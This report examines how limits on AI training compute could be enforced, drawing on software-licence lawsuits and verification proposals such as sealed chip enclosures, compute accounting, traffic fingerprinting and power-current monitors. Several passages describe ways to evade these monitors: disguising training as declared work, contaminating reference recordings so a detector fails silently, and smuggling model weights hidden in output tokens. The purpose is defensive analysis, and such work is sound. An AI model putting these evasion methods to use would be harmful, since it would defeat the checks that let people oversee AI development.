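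A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and a battery that keeps them working when the power is off. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

Tamper evidence may be enough when the operator would have to tamper with many chips to gain much. Suppose an operator secretly opened 1,000 of its 10,000 enclosures, and an inspector examined 50 at random. If the inspector could always recognize an opened enclosure, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If the operator opened only 100, the inspector would miss them all about 60 percent of the time. But 100 H100s would provide only 876,000 chip-hours in a year, about an eighth of what a 10^25 FLOP training run needs under the earlier assumptions.

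However, the inspector might arrive after the operator has finished the model. A strict cap needs an enclosure that stops the chip, but this makes false alarms much more expensive. If the sensors wrongly destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.

The enclosure is difficult to build because it must let air or liquid through to cool the chip, and a chip such as Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure makes the engineering easier, but then one successful break-in exposes many chips, and technicians can't replace a broken part without breaking the seal.

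Petrie and Aarne say that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters more than whether a break-in is possible. Ansari expects companies to rely mostly on flaws in firmware and software, which existing protections can address in principle. A state could open and edit individual chips in a specialized laboratory, but doing so thousands of times would make little economic sense. He worries more about a state inserting a hidden flaw during manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem.

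Building the guarantee processor into the chip would give the best protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the new hardware would displace the old ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker started work. Replacing the network card on existing machines with a FlexHEG version would be faster, but an attacker could disconnect the card more easily.

### Flaws in the license manager itself

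Adding a check also gives outsiders another program to attack. In early 2016 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University warned that a memory-handling flaw in FlexNet's license server manager and vendor daemon could let an attacker on the network run code on the license server without logging in.

In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's advisory *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter* listed six flaws in a license manager that also works with dongles. The worst received the maximum severity score of 10. Attackers could potentially forge license files, take control of a machine or stop other software that relied on CodeMeter. Siemens and Rockwell Automation were among the manufacturers whose industrial products included it, so factories were exposed through a component that was there only to protect a supplier's licenses.

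A flaw in an AI guarantee processor could be worse, because the processor would have access to valuable models and be able to stop the chips that run them. Most large data centers might also depend on the same design.

### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

Nvidia opposes such controls largely for this reason. In the company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a control capable of disabling chips remotely would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centers. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Reber published the post in August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips.

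Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide encryption that officials could unlock. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls them. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

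Nvidia's products show that it doesn't object to every limit on a customer's chip. It sold cards with the mining limiter, and its vGPU software slows virtual machines that have no license. Unlike secret controls, both limits were ones customers could learn about before they bought, but both restricted working hardware to serve Nvidia's business.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to Nvidia directly, but it defends only a US bill that would require chip makers to verify the location of exported chips. The group says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also require the Departments of Commerce and Defense to study further measures, including tamper protection and ways to slow chips down. The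 government could make these mandatory within two years, so Nvidia has some reason to treat location checks as a possible first step.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues addressed the same concern four months before Nvidia's post. Their guarantee processor would have a design that anyone could inspect, unlike the Clipper chip, whose encryption algorithm was secret. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Several states could also share control over the rules, so no government could change them alone.

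These safeguards address the objection about secrecy better than the one about remote control. The same proposal would let the guarantee processor block a chip that hadn't installed a firmware update for some period, such as three months. That would solve the problem posed by the faulty Nvidia driver, which had no expiry date. But whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by withholding an update. Requiring several governments to approve each update would prevent any one of them from issuing a harmful rule alone, but if approval had to be unanimous, any of them could shut down the chips by refusing to sign.

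## Detecting excess use afterwards

A well-protected check makes cheating difficult, but an operator may still get past it, so the issuer needs another way to detect excess use. Software publishers face this problem with counterfeit license files. A customer who can forge a license can set its own limit, and the license server will then allow use beyond what the customer bought.

Publishers came to rely on usage logs that the customer keeps, audits under the license contract, and telemetry that the software sends back to the publisher. These sources of evidence differ mainly in who can falsify them.

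### Logs, audits and telemetry

A usage log is the easiest evidence to falsify. FlexNet's optional report log is a file on the customer's own machine, so the customer can edit or delete entries. The customer may not need to, because the log covers only requests to the license server that writes it. If some engineers use counterfeit licenses elsewhere, an accurate log can still omit all of their work.

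In an audit, the publisher or its accountants examine the customer's records and computers. The customer can't prepare for every question, but it usually knows the audit is coming, so it has time to delete files or leave machines off its list. A publisher that suspects counterfeiting may therefore ask for more than records. Vondran Legal, a law firm that advertises to customers in such disputes, says Synopsys may ask to examine customers' computers forensically.

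With telemetry, the program checks for signs of a counterfeit license and reports them to the publisher over the internet. The customer can't delete a report the publisher has received, but can stop reports from getting through by keeping the computer offline or blocking the connection. Because the publisher holds the reports, an accused customer has to trust them or ask a court for access.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How the customer can defeat it | What the publisher could falsify |
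|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Customer | Edit it, delete it or work outside it | Very little |
| Audit | Auditor | Hide machines or delete files beforehand | The auditor's count, if the auditor works for the publisher |
| Telemetry | Publisher | Keep the software offline or block the reports | The stored reports |

### Synopsys v. Ubiquiti

Synopsys's lawsuit against Ubiquiti Networks, a San Jose maker of networking equipment, depended heavily on telemetry. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized Synopsys's allegations in an early order in the case, *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc., et al.*

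According to Synopsys, Ubiquiti contacted it in September 2013. Ubiquiti's project lead, Ching-Han Tsai, said the company planned to build a chip design team and was interested in 21 licenses. On November 26, Synopsys gave Ubiquiti a 90-day trial license to run a program called VCS on two computers in San Jose. The license prohibited Ubiquiti from designing products with the software or tampering with the license keys. Six days later, Tsai asked Synopsys to switch the trial key to another computer's host ID. Synopsys alleges that he wanted to run the software on computers the license didn't cover.

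In April and May 2014, Synopsys issued more trial keys to UNIL, a Ubiquiti subsidiary with an office in Taipei. The keys allowed only one or two copies of a program to run at once, worked only with license servers on specific computers, and expired after two to four weeks. Synopsys alleges that UNIL employees started using counterfeit keys on April 16 and 17, while they still had valid trial keys.

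Synopsys discovered the alleged counterfeiting in March 2016. It counted at least 39,000 uses of counterfeit keys, 66 of them by Tsai, and linked the uses to at least 15 names, some of which matched employees' names. Synopsys sent Ubiquiti a cease-and-desist notice in May 2016 and alleges that the use continued afterwards. It sued on February 3, 2017.

Synopsys detected the counterfeit keys about 23 months after April 16, 2014. The delay may have been closer to 27 months, because Synopsys also alleges that people acting for Ubiquiti used counterfeit keys for VCS shortly after the first trial license. Synopsys took about 11 more months to go to court.

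Under the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. In 23 months, an AI operator could use them to complete about 24 such training runs, one after another, before the issuer noticed the first.

### The dispute over telemetry

Ubiquiti and UNIL called the telemetry spyware. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2018), they alleged that Synopsys and its anti-piracy contractor had secretly embedded it in the software, collected confidential data about their systems and disclosed it to third parties. They said this violated a nondisclosure agreement and several laws, including the main federal anti-hacking law. Synopsys replied that UNIL had downloaded the software voluntarily and that the telemetry had not damaged any system.

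On March 13, 2018, the judge dismissed seven of UNIL's eight counterclaims. He found the fraud theory implausible and said the hacking claims lacked sufficient evidence of loss or damage, but he allowed UNIL to try again on most of the claims. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether a publisher may hide telemetry in its software.

The defendants also wanted to examine the evidence against them. In May 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2018) that a defense expert could see the telemetry data, but not the Synopsys manuals and technical documents that were also in dispute. The issuer of a compute limit would face similar demands, because an operator accused using secret measurements will want to know how the issuer made them.

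The names in the telemetry did not settle whether Ubiquiti was responsible for its employees' actions. In June 2018, the judge let Synopsys add new racketeering allegations, finding enough evidence that Ubiquiti may have willfully ignored employees' misconduct, according to Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*. Law360 also reported that Synopsys accused Ubiquiti that October of destroying tens of thousands of relevant files, and that Ubiquiti said the destruction was unintentional.

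The case ended on January 24, 2019, with a permanent injunction and a stipulated judgment, one whose terms the parties had agreed on. The court's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2019) order dismissed both sides' claims for good, removed Tsai from the case and left each party to pay its own costs. No jury decided whether Ubiquiti had used counterfeit keys or whether the telemetry was spyware.

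### Synopsys v. Sunlune

Sunlune, a chip design company, signed an agreement with Synopsys in February 2023 to license only some of Synopsys's products, according to Midpage's *Synopsys Inc v Sunlune Corporation*. Synopsys alleged that Sunlune used counterfeit keys more than 11,000 times, and possibly more than 15,000, partly to run products it had not licensed. An audit limited to the licensed products could have missed all use of the others.

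The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Sunlune tried to represent itself, although a corporation needs a lawyer in federal court. On November 15, 2024, the court granted Synopsys a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when the other side doesn't properly defend itself. Midpage's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation* (2024) reports that the court awarded $27.5 million and a permanent injunction. Robertson's *Synopsys awarded $27.5 million in US copyright infringement suit over software licensing* (2024) confirms the amount. It equals 11,000 violations at $2,500 each, the maximum per violation under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

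The court found willful misconduct and destruction of evidence. But in a default case, a court generally accepts the plaintiff's well-pleaded allegations as true, so no trial tested Synopsys's count of violations. Synopsys acted much faster than it had against Ubiquiti. Only 21 months passed between Sunlune's license agreement and the judgment, less time than Synopsys had needed just to detect the alleged use at UNIL. Synopsys's competitor Cadence has since brought similar claims in *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026).

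### What telemetry misses

Telemetry can catch only installations that connect to the internet. Software running with a counterfeit key on an isolated computer sends no report, so it is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. These cases therefore can't show how many customers escaped detection.

Suppose telemetry leads a publisher to 100 firms with counterfeit keys. The publisher has missed another 100 if half of all such firms let the software connect to the internet, but 1,900 if only one in twenty does. The court records would look the same in both cases, and they leave out customers who paid after receiving a letter and never went to court.

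This problem would probably be worse with AI. Some engineers with counterfeit keys may not have known that the software was reporting them, but a data-center operator planning to break a compute limit would know about the monitoring and could disconnect its chips first. The issuer would therefore have to treat a missing report as a warning, much as IBM charges for a mainframe's full capacity when a monthly report doesn't arrive.

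AI researchers have proposed several ways to detect hidden computation without relying on the operator's log. Each compares the operator's claims with evidence that is harder to falsify.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the issuer calculates how much work an operator's chips could have done, then subtracts the work that the operator has declared and the issuer has verified. If little remains, the operator can't have carried out a large hidden training run on those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this method.

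In the simplest version, the issuer counts the chips and the hours they were active, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server. It then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

The issuer has to assume a high utilization, or an operator could run its declared work more efficiently than expected and secretly use the spare hours. But this can make an honest operator look suspicious. A declared run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s takes 7.0 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. If the issuer assumes 50 percent, it will accept only 5.6 million of those hours, leaving 1.4 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the issuer could give operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps in return for payment, since more efficient operators would save money.

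Another version estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is difficult because the energy needed for an operation depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed, the cooling and how often the chip has to fetch data from memory. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because this can be more efficient than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be ordinary repetition or half of another model's training. An agreement could limit repetition, but banning it would make training much less efficient.

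The remaining version checks whether each chip's electrical and network activity looks like the declared work. An operator might be able to imitate that activity while doing the declared work in fewer hours, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

All three versions leave some chip-hours unexplained, and the same unexplained percentage can hide far more training on a large cluster than on a small one. This table covers 30 days of continuous operation and again assumes H100s, BF16 arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

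| Unexplained share | Share of 10^25 FLOP with 10,000 chips | Share with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 103% |

Over a full year, an operator could hide a 10^25 FLOP run in a 10 percent gap, even on the smaller cluster. The issuer would have to carry the unexplained hours forward from month to month, so the operator couldn't start each month with a new margin of error.

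Sealed hardware such as FlexHEG could make the accounts more precise. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could issue signed receipts for every job and confirm when chips were idle. But compute accounting covers only chips that the issuer knows about, so an operator could present perfect accounts for a known data center while running a secret one.

### Re-running declared work

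An operator could balance its accounts by declaring work that never took place. To catch this, the issuer can repeat part of the work. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the issuer can pick two consecutive copies at random, resume training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result closely matches the later one. It can check inference by rerunning a sample of users' requests.

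The issuer shouldn't do this on the operator's machines, but the operator won't want its models to leave the building. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The issuer supplies and secures the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the cluster.

A matching result doesn't prove that the operator did the work as declared. An operator might fabricate a set of records that passes the test, or declare real work but overstate how much computation it used. The issuer can make fabrication harder by requiring training to start from a random point and use the data in a random order, and by testing whether each saved copy of the model has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defenses. Requiring a random data order doesn't work when the model generates its own data during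 training.

Re-running and compute accounting reinforce each other. Accounting relies on re-running to confirm the declared work, and it limits how much computation an operator has available to fabricate records. Neither requires an exact match, because the same program can give slightly different results on AI chips. The issuer therefore has to decide how much difference to accept.

### Fingerprinting all traffic

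A secret training run is much less useful if the operator can't get the finished model out of the data center. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data center.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. A device on every line into the building computes the hashes and sends only those to the issuer, while the operator keeps the original data. The issuer can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

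The operator still keeps the log, as a FlexNet customer does, but it can no longer change an entry without the issuer noticing. Random checks can also work for a very large log. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 percent.

The design also addresses Ubiquiti's complaint about hidden telemetry. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the issuer, so the operator can confirm that the device sends only hashes. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them to hide a message. The device also replaces traffic details that could carry secret information, and it releases data on a fixed schedule because timing could also carry a message.

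Some information could still get out. An AI model's answers vary slightly for reasons the issuer can't fully check, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. Software that gives the same answer every time could close most of this gap, and some developers have made progress on it. An operator that faked hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day, so smuggling out the same model would take around 20 million years.

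Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The issuer would also have to make sure the data center had no other way to communicate, such as radio signals or people carrying storage devices. The design wouldn't stop an operator from using a secret model inside the building and sending out only a short answer.

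### Measuring the supply current

A sensor on a chip's power cable can collect evidence without running any software on the chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much computation could be hidden without contradicting a record of power use. In a later experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) asked whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

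Kimpson clamped a current sensor to one of the power supplies of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work consisted of inference and idling. Kimpson also recorded open training and five ways of disguising it:

- time-sharing, in which training alternates with inference
- co-location, in which both run on the chip as separate processes
- jitter, which makes the timing of training steps irregular
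- padding, another change to the timing
- a power cap, which lowers the chip's power limit

The detector was trained only on recordings of the declared work, so nobody had to predict how an operator would cheat. It scored how unusual each five-second stretch of current was, and flagged scores above a threshold that Kimpson had set with separate recordings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead trained a classifier on examples of training and other work. Kimpson reports that the classifier was 97 percent accurate on unfamiliar types of model, but caught only 48 to 88 percent of one kind of disguised training that was not among its examples. An additional test raised the share caught to at least 98 percent.

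Kimpson's detector flagged all the co-located training and at least 99.9 percent of the training disguised in the other four ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive stretches. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden by time-sharing, typically within three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

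The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms during inference. Even at that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all, so they would have to look for alarms that affected many chips at once.

### A corrupt reference recording

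The detector depends on reference recordings that define what declared work looks like. Someone has to make these recordings on the operator's chips, so the operator may be able to interfere with them.

When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the constant alarms make the mistake easy to notice.

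If the reference recordings are contaminated, a detector can fail without any visible sign. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the detector's threshold. This raised the threshold, and the detector missed all of the co-located training in the run that most closely resembled declared work. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have thought it was working perfectly. Testing it with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99 percent of that training.

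An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson included idling in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to train the detector. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

Kimpson concludes that inspectors need to witness the reference recordings and make sure no training takes place during them. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of inference on other days. Afterwards, they should test the monitor with disguised training that closely resembles the declared work.

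The results come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector, and they didn't include the kind on which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had performed worst. A commercial data center would also run many models under changing demand, and each kind of work would need its own reference recordings.

Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip did something its operator had not declared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI. It also flagged a training run that discarded every change to the model and so produced nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

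## Making a breach costly

An alarm or an unexplained gap in the accounts gives an issuer a reason to investigate, but does not by itself penalize the operator. Software publishers make breaches expensive by suing. One US law suits them unusually well because it punishes bypassing a license check, even one that was easy to defeat.

### A law that protects weak locks

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The section also bans trade in tools made mainly for circumvention.

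Under the statute, a measure "effectively" controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people need information or a process authorized by the copyright owner to get in. The definition doesn't depend on how strong the measure is. A program that won't start without a valid license file fits it easily.

Film studios tested the point in court in 2000. They had sold DVDs since 1997 encrypted with a system called CSS, and hundreds of manufacturers held licenses to build players that could unlock them. In September 1999, a 15-year-old Norwegian and two people he had met online worked out the system's secrets from a licensed player, and he published a program that unlocked the discs. A hacker magazine then posted the program on its website. The defendants argued that a system so easily broken could not effectively control access. Kaplan (2000), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, saw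 "no serious question" that posting the program violated the Act.

The court barred the magazine from posting the program or linking to it, but by then many other websites had copies. If a regulator's signing key leaked, the regulator might similarly have an excellent case against whoever published it, but thousands of chips would still accept forged licenses.

Section 1201 has exceptions, including some for security testing and for making programs work together. Another exception lets people disable a feature that collects personal information about their online activities, but only under narrow conditions. One is that the user received no conspicuous notice of the collection, so publishers have a legal reason to disclose their telemetry.

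An AI compute limit probably couldn't rely on section 1201, because the section protects access to copyrighted works, and a chip's arithmetic isn't one. A chip maker could argue that the firmware is a copyrighted program and that an operator who defeats the check gains unauthorized access to it. But in 2004 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument by the printer maker Lexmark about a program in its printers, partly because anyone who bought a printer already had access to the program. A regulator might also be unable to sue, because section 1203 gives that right to anyone injured by a violation, which describes a software publisher much better. A law that creates a compute limit should therefore include its own ban on circumvention and specify who enforces it.

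### AzurEngine and the counterfeit checkout

AzurEngine, a San Diego startup, was designing a processor for deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In June 2019, Synopsys began receiving telemetry reports that people associated with AzurEngine were using Synopsys's chip design software, although AzurEngine had no current license. Synopsys alleged more than 15,000 uses of counterfeit license keys. AzurEngine said it had believed its access was valid because a Chinese business partner had claimed to provide it.

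In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion*, Burns issued a preliminary injunction on August 15, 2019. He reasoned that the software's license checkout was an access control, since the program would not run without it, and that the counterfeit keys circumvented it. A single use would have been enough for a violation. AzurEngine's belief that it had a license didn't help, because even a real license would not have allowed it to use counterfeit keys. Under section 1203, a court can reduce the damages for someone who had no reason to know about the violation, but the violation still stands.

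AzurEngine also argued that US law didn't apply because it had reached the software through servers in China. Burns called this a red herring, since the company's engineers worked in the United States. Citing an earlier case, he noted that large-scale pirates could otherwise escape liability by placing their servers abroad.

The injunction came about two months after the first telemetry reports, which is very fast for a lawsuit. Under the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s could still complete two training runs of 10^25 FLOP in that time. AzurEngine told the court that even a two-week suspension could seriously delay a major chip project. Burns gave this no weight because the benefit was "ill-gotten". An AI developer caught halfway through a training run would make the same argument with much more money at stake, and some judges might be more sympathetic.

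Synopsys's director of license compliance described another problem with letting violations continue. Customers had asked him why they should pay if others could get the software for free. The same problem would arise with a compute limit, since developers who obey it have to compete with those who don't.

### License servers in China

Yunjing Intelligent Innovation and its subsidiaries, which make Narwal robot vacuum cleaners, were harder to reach than AzurEngine. They are in China and say they have no employees, equipment or operations in the United States. Cadence, Synopsys's main competitor, sued them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (order in *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd*, 2026).

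Cadence's license manager works much like FlexNet and normally runs on the customer's own server. Cadence alleges that the defendants downloaded altered copies of its software from file-sharing sites and used counterfeit license files to run them.

Cadence's telemetry recorded more than 200,000 allegedly unauthorized uses between January 2022 and July 2025, or about 4,700 a month. The data included at least 80 usernames linked to email addresses at narwal.com. Cadence says it has asked the defendants in writing for an audit since at least 2024, and that they didn't comply. The records continue for about three months after the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on April 21, 2025. If the data are right, neither the letters nor the lawsuit stopped the use promptly.

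The defendants' lawyer in China declared that company policy prohibits unlicensed software. But when Cadence asked the defendants where any Cadence software on their computers had come from, they named a third-party website. They also said the software could be installed and used without an internet connection. Even if that is true, the computers that sent the 200,000 reports must have connected at some point.

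### Where the circumvention took place

US courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The law can still apply to a case with foreign elements if the conduct it focuses on took place in the United States. Section 1201 focuses on circumvention, so Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín had to decide where someone in China circumvents an access control when the license server is in China but the license files come from California.

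An appeals court had earlier compared circumvention to breaking into a house, and said that the location of the lock matters, not that of the tool. The defendants argued that the lock was the license manager on their own servers, while Cadence argued that it was the license file, which Cadence generates in San Jose. The judge held instead that the license manager and license file together form the process that controls access. Because Cadence generates and maintains the license files in California, she treated the alleged circumvention as domestic.

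The defendants objected that Cadence had never made a license file for them, since they weren't customers. The judge answered that the license file system existed in California whether or not Cadence had used it for these companies. She didn't consider AzurEngine decisive, because Burns had not specified which conduct he meant or where the access control was.

The ruling relies heavily on the publisher's only step, issuing the license file, which happens before the software runs. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* calls the result correct but "sweeping". It argues that, in practice, US copyright holders should be able to claim the Act's protection worldwide if part of the access control runs through a US server.

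A country that issued compute licenses could try the same reasoning. If it signed every license at home, its courts might claim jurisdiction over an operator abroad who used forged ones. That would let the country bring a case but wouldn't give its officials access to the foreign data center.

### An automatic "I agree"

The court also needed power over the companies themselves. It based this partly on their knowledge that Cadence was in the United States and would be harmed there, and partly on Cadence's license agreement, which sends disputes to California courts.

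The defendants said they had never accepted that agreement, because the installer from the website clicked through the terms automatically. Judge Martínez-Olguín ruled that choosing such an installer counted as agreement, at least at this stage of the case. A federal court in Pennsylvania had decided a similar case the other way in 2021, reasoning that a pirate who pays nothing has given nothing in exchange for a license. Martínez-Olguín replied that an exchange doesn't have to involve money.

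She also considered whether employees could bind the company. Narwal had advertised jobs for engineers skilled in Cadence's software, which nobody can lawfully use without a license. Together with the 80 accounts, the advertisements were enough for now to suggest that the company knew about and approved of the use. Investigators of a compute breach could look for similar evidence, such as job advertisements or purchases that make little sense for a company staying within its allowance.

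On March 17, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. It had to assume that Cadence's well-pleaded allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that Narwal did anything wrong. No judgment on the merits is known as of December 2026. One of the defendants has filed two antitrust lawsuits in China against Cadence's subsidiaries there. Neon used a similar countermeasure when it took its complaints about IBM to the European Union.

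### Damages for each act

A publisher can claim its actual losses and the violator's profits under the Act, or choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every alleged use as a separate act, the totals would be large:

| Case | Alleged uses | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzurEngine | 15,000 | $3 million | $37.5 million |
| Yunjing | 200,000 | $40 million | $500 million |

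A court can triple the damages if the same party commits another violation within three years of a judgment. Willful circumvention for profit is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from the criminal penalties.

Collecting the money is a separate problem. Narwal has paid for social media advertising in the United States and promoted its products at a conference in Nevada, so it probably has American business to lose. A company with no sales or assets abroad could ignore a foreign judgment and lose little.

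Damages per act would also be a poor model for a compute limit. An engineer who uses a counterfeit key every morning commits hundreds of violations a year, but an AI operator might disable the check once and then run 10,000 chips for a month. Damages of $2,500 for that single act would be about 0.02 percent of the $14 million that the 7.0 million chip-hours would cost at $2 each. Even if the law counted each chip separately, the maximum of $25 million would be only 1.8 times the cost of the chip time. A penalty, like a limit, needs a sensible unit, and the obvious one is the amount of excess computation.

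### When the seller pays the penalty

Cadence has also been the target of enforcement. In 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology, which is under military control, on the Entity List, an export blacklist, because of the university's work on supercomputers. Cadence kept supplying the university through an alias, the Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, announced a settlement in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Cadence admitted to 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020, involving hardware, software and technology that the Bureau valued at about $45.3 million.

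The alias was not very hard to detect, because equipment for the Central South CAD Center stood on the university's campus and the two shared personnel. Cadence still took more than three years after the first illegal shipment to freeze sales. It then agreed to transfer the center's contracts to Phytium, another company linked to the university, and the transfer led to two more violations.

In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty to criminal charges and took a one-time charge of $140.6 million to settle the cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025). That amount is about three times the value of the exports. The settlement didn't make the university pay anything. The US government punished the company it could reach, more than four years after the last violation. By then the university had used the products for years.

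This is probably how a ban on selling chips to an operator would work too. The threat would fall on chip makers and distributors, and they would have to find out who their customers really were. Careful checks would lose them sales, which gives them a reason not to look. A fine of several times the value of the sale helps to offset that incentive, provided the seller expects someone to discover the deal.

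Export rules can also cut off support. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* (2025) notes that US rules forbid companies from most dealings with goods they know were exported illegally. A chip maker that learned of a smuggled chip would therefore have good reason to refuse repairs and updates. The law firm also warns that China's secrecy laws make investigations there harder, which would hinder audits of operators in the country.

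### Customers who lost access

In three episodes since 2020, whole groups of customers have lost access to engineering software because of government restrictions or war.

The US government added the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University to the Entity List in mid-2020. MathWorks, an American company, then ended their access to MATLAB, a program that engineers use for numerical calculations. The cutoff is well documented, but there is only weak evidence of what users did next. Press reports quoted students who discussed free alternatives and pirated copies, which shows that people considered both options but not how many switched to either.

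After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Autodesk, Siemens, Ansys and other vendors of engineering software suspended new business in Russia. Their announcements are reliable evidence that they stopped selling, but not that installed software stopped working. A subscription ends when the customer can't renew it, but a permanent license tied to a local server can keep an old version running for years. Press reports said some Russian firms turned to pirated copies and others to domestic products, but they gave no sound basis for estimating how many did each. In March 2022, Russian officials considered lifting penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. The proposal does not appear to have become law, but a Russian firm could reasonably have concluded that prosecution was unlikely.

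The shortest episode, which affected the largest market, began in late May 2025, when the US Commerce Department restricted Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens from selling chip design software to China. It lifted the restrictions about six weeks later, in early July. The companies disclosed both changes publicly, so the dates are reliable. The restrictions mainly stopped new sales and support, and a Chinese firm with a valid license file on its own server could generally keep working. Synopsys later told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China. They ended too soon to show whether customers would have turned to counterfeit licenses once their own expired.

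Washington lifted the restrictions as part of a trade agreement that also covered China's exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. An AI operator protected by a large state could hope for a similar bargain. If a government can trade away a penalty for something it wants more, operators will take that penalty less seriously from the start.

### Penalties for a compute limit

A fine deters a breach only if the operator expects to lose more than it gains. The operator will also consider the chance of never having to pay:

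minimum fine = gain from the breach ÷ chance of having to pay

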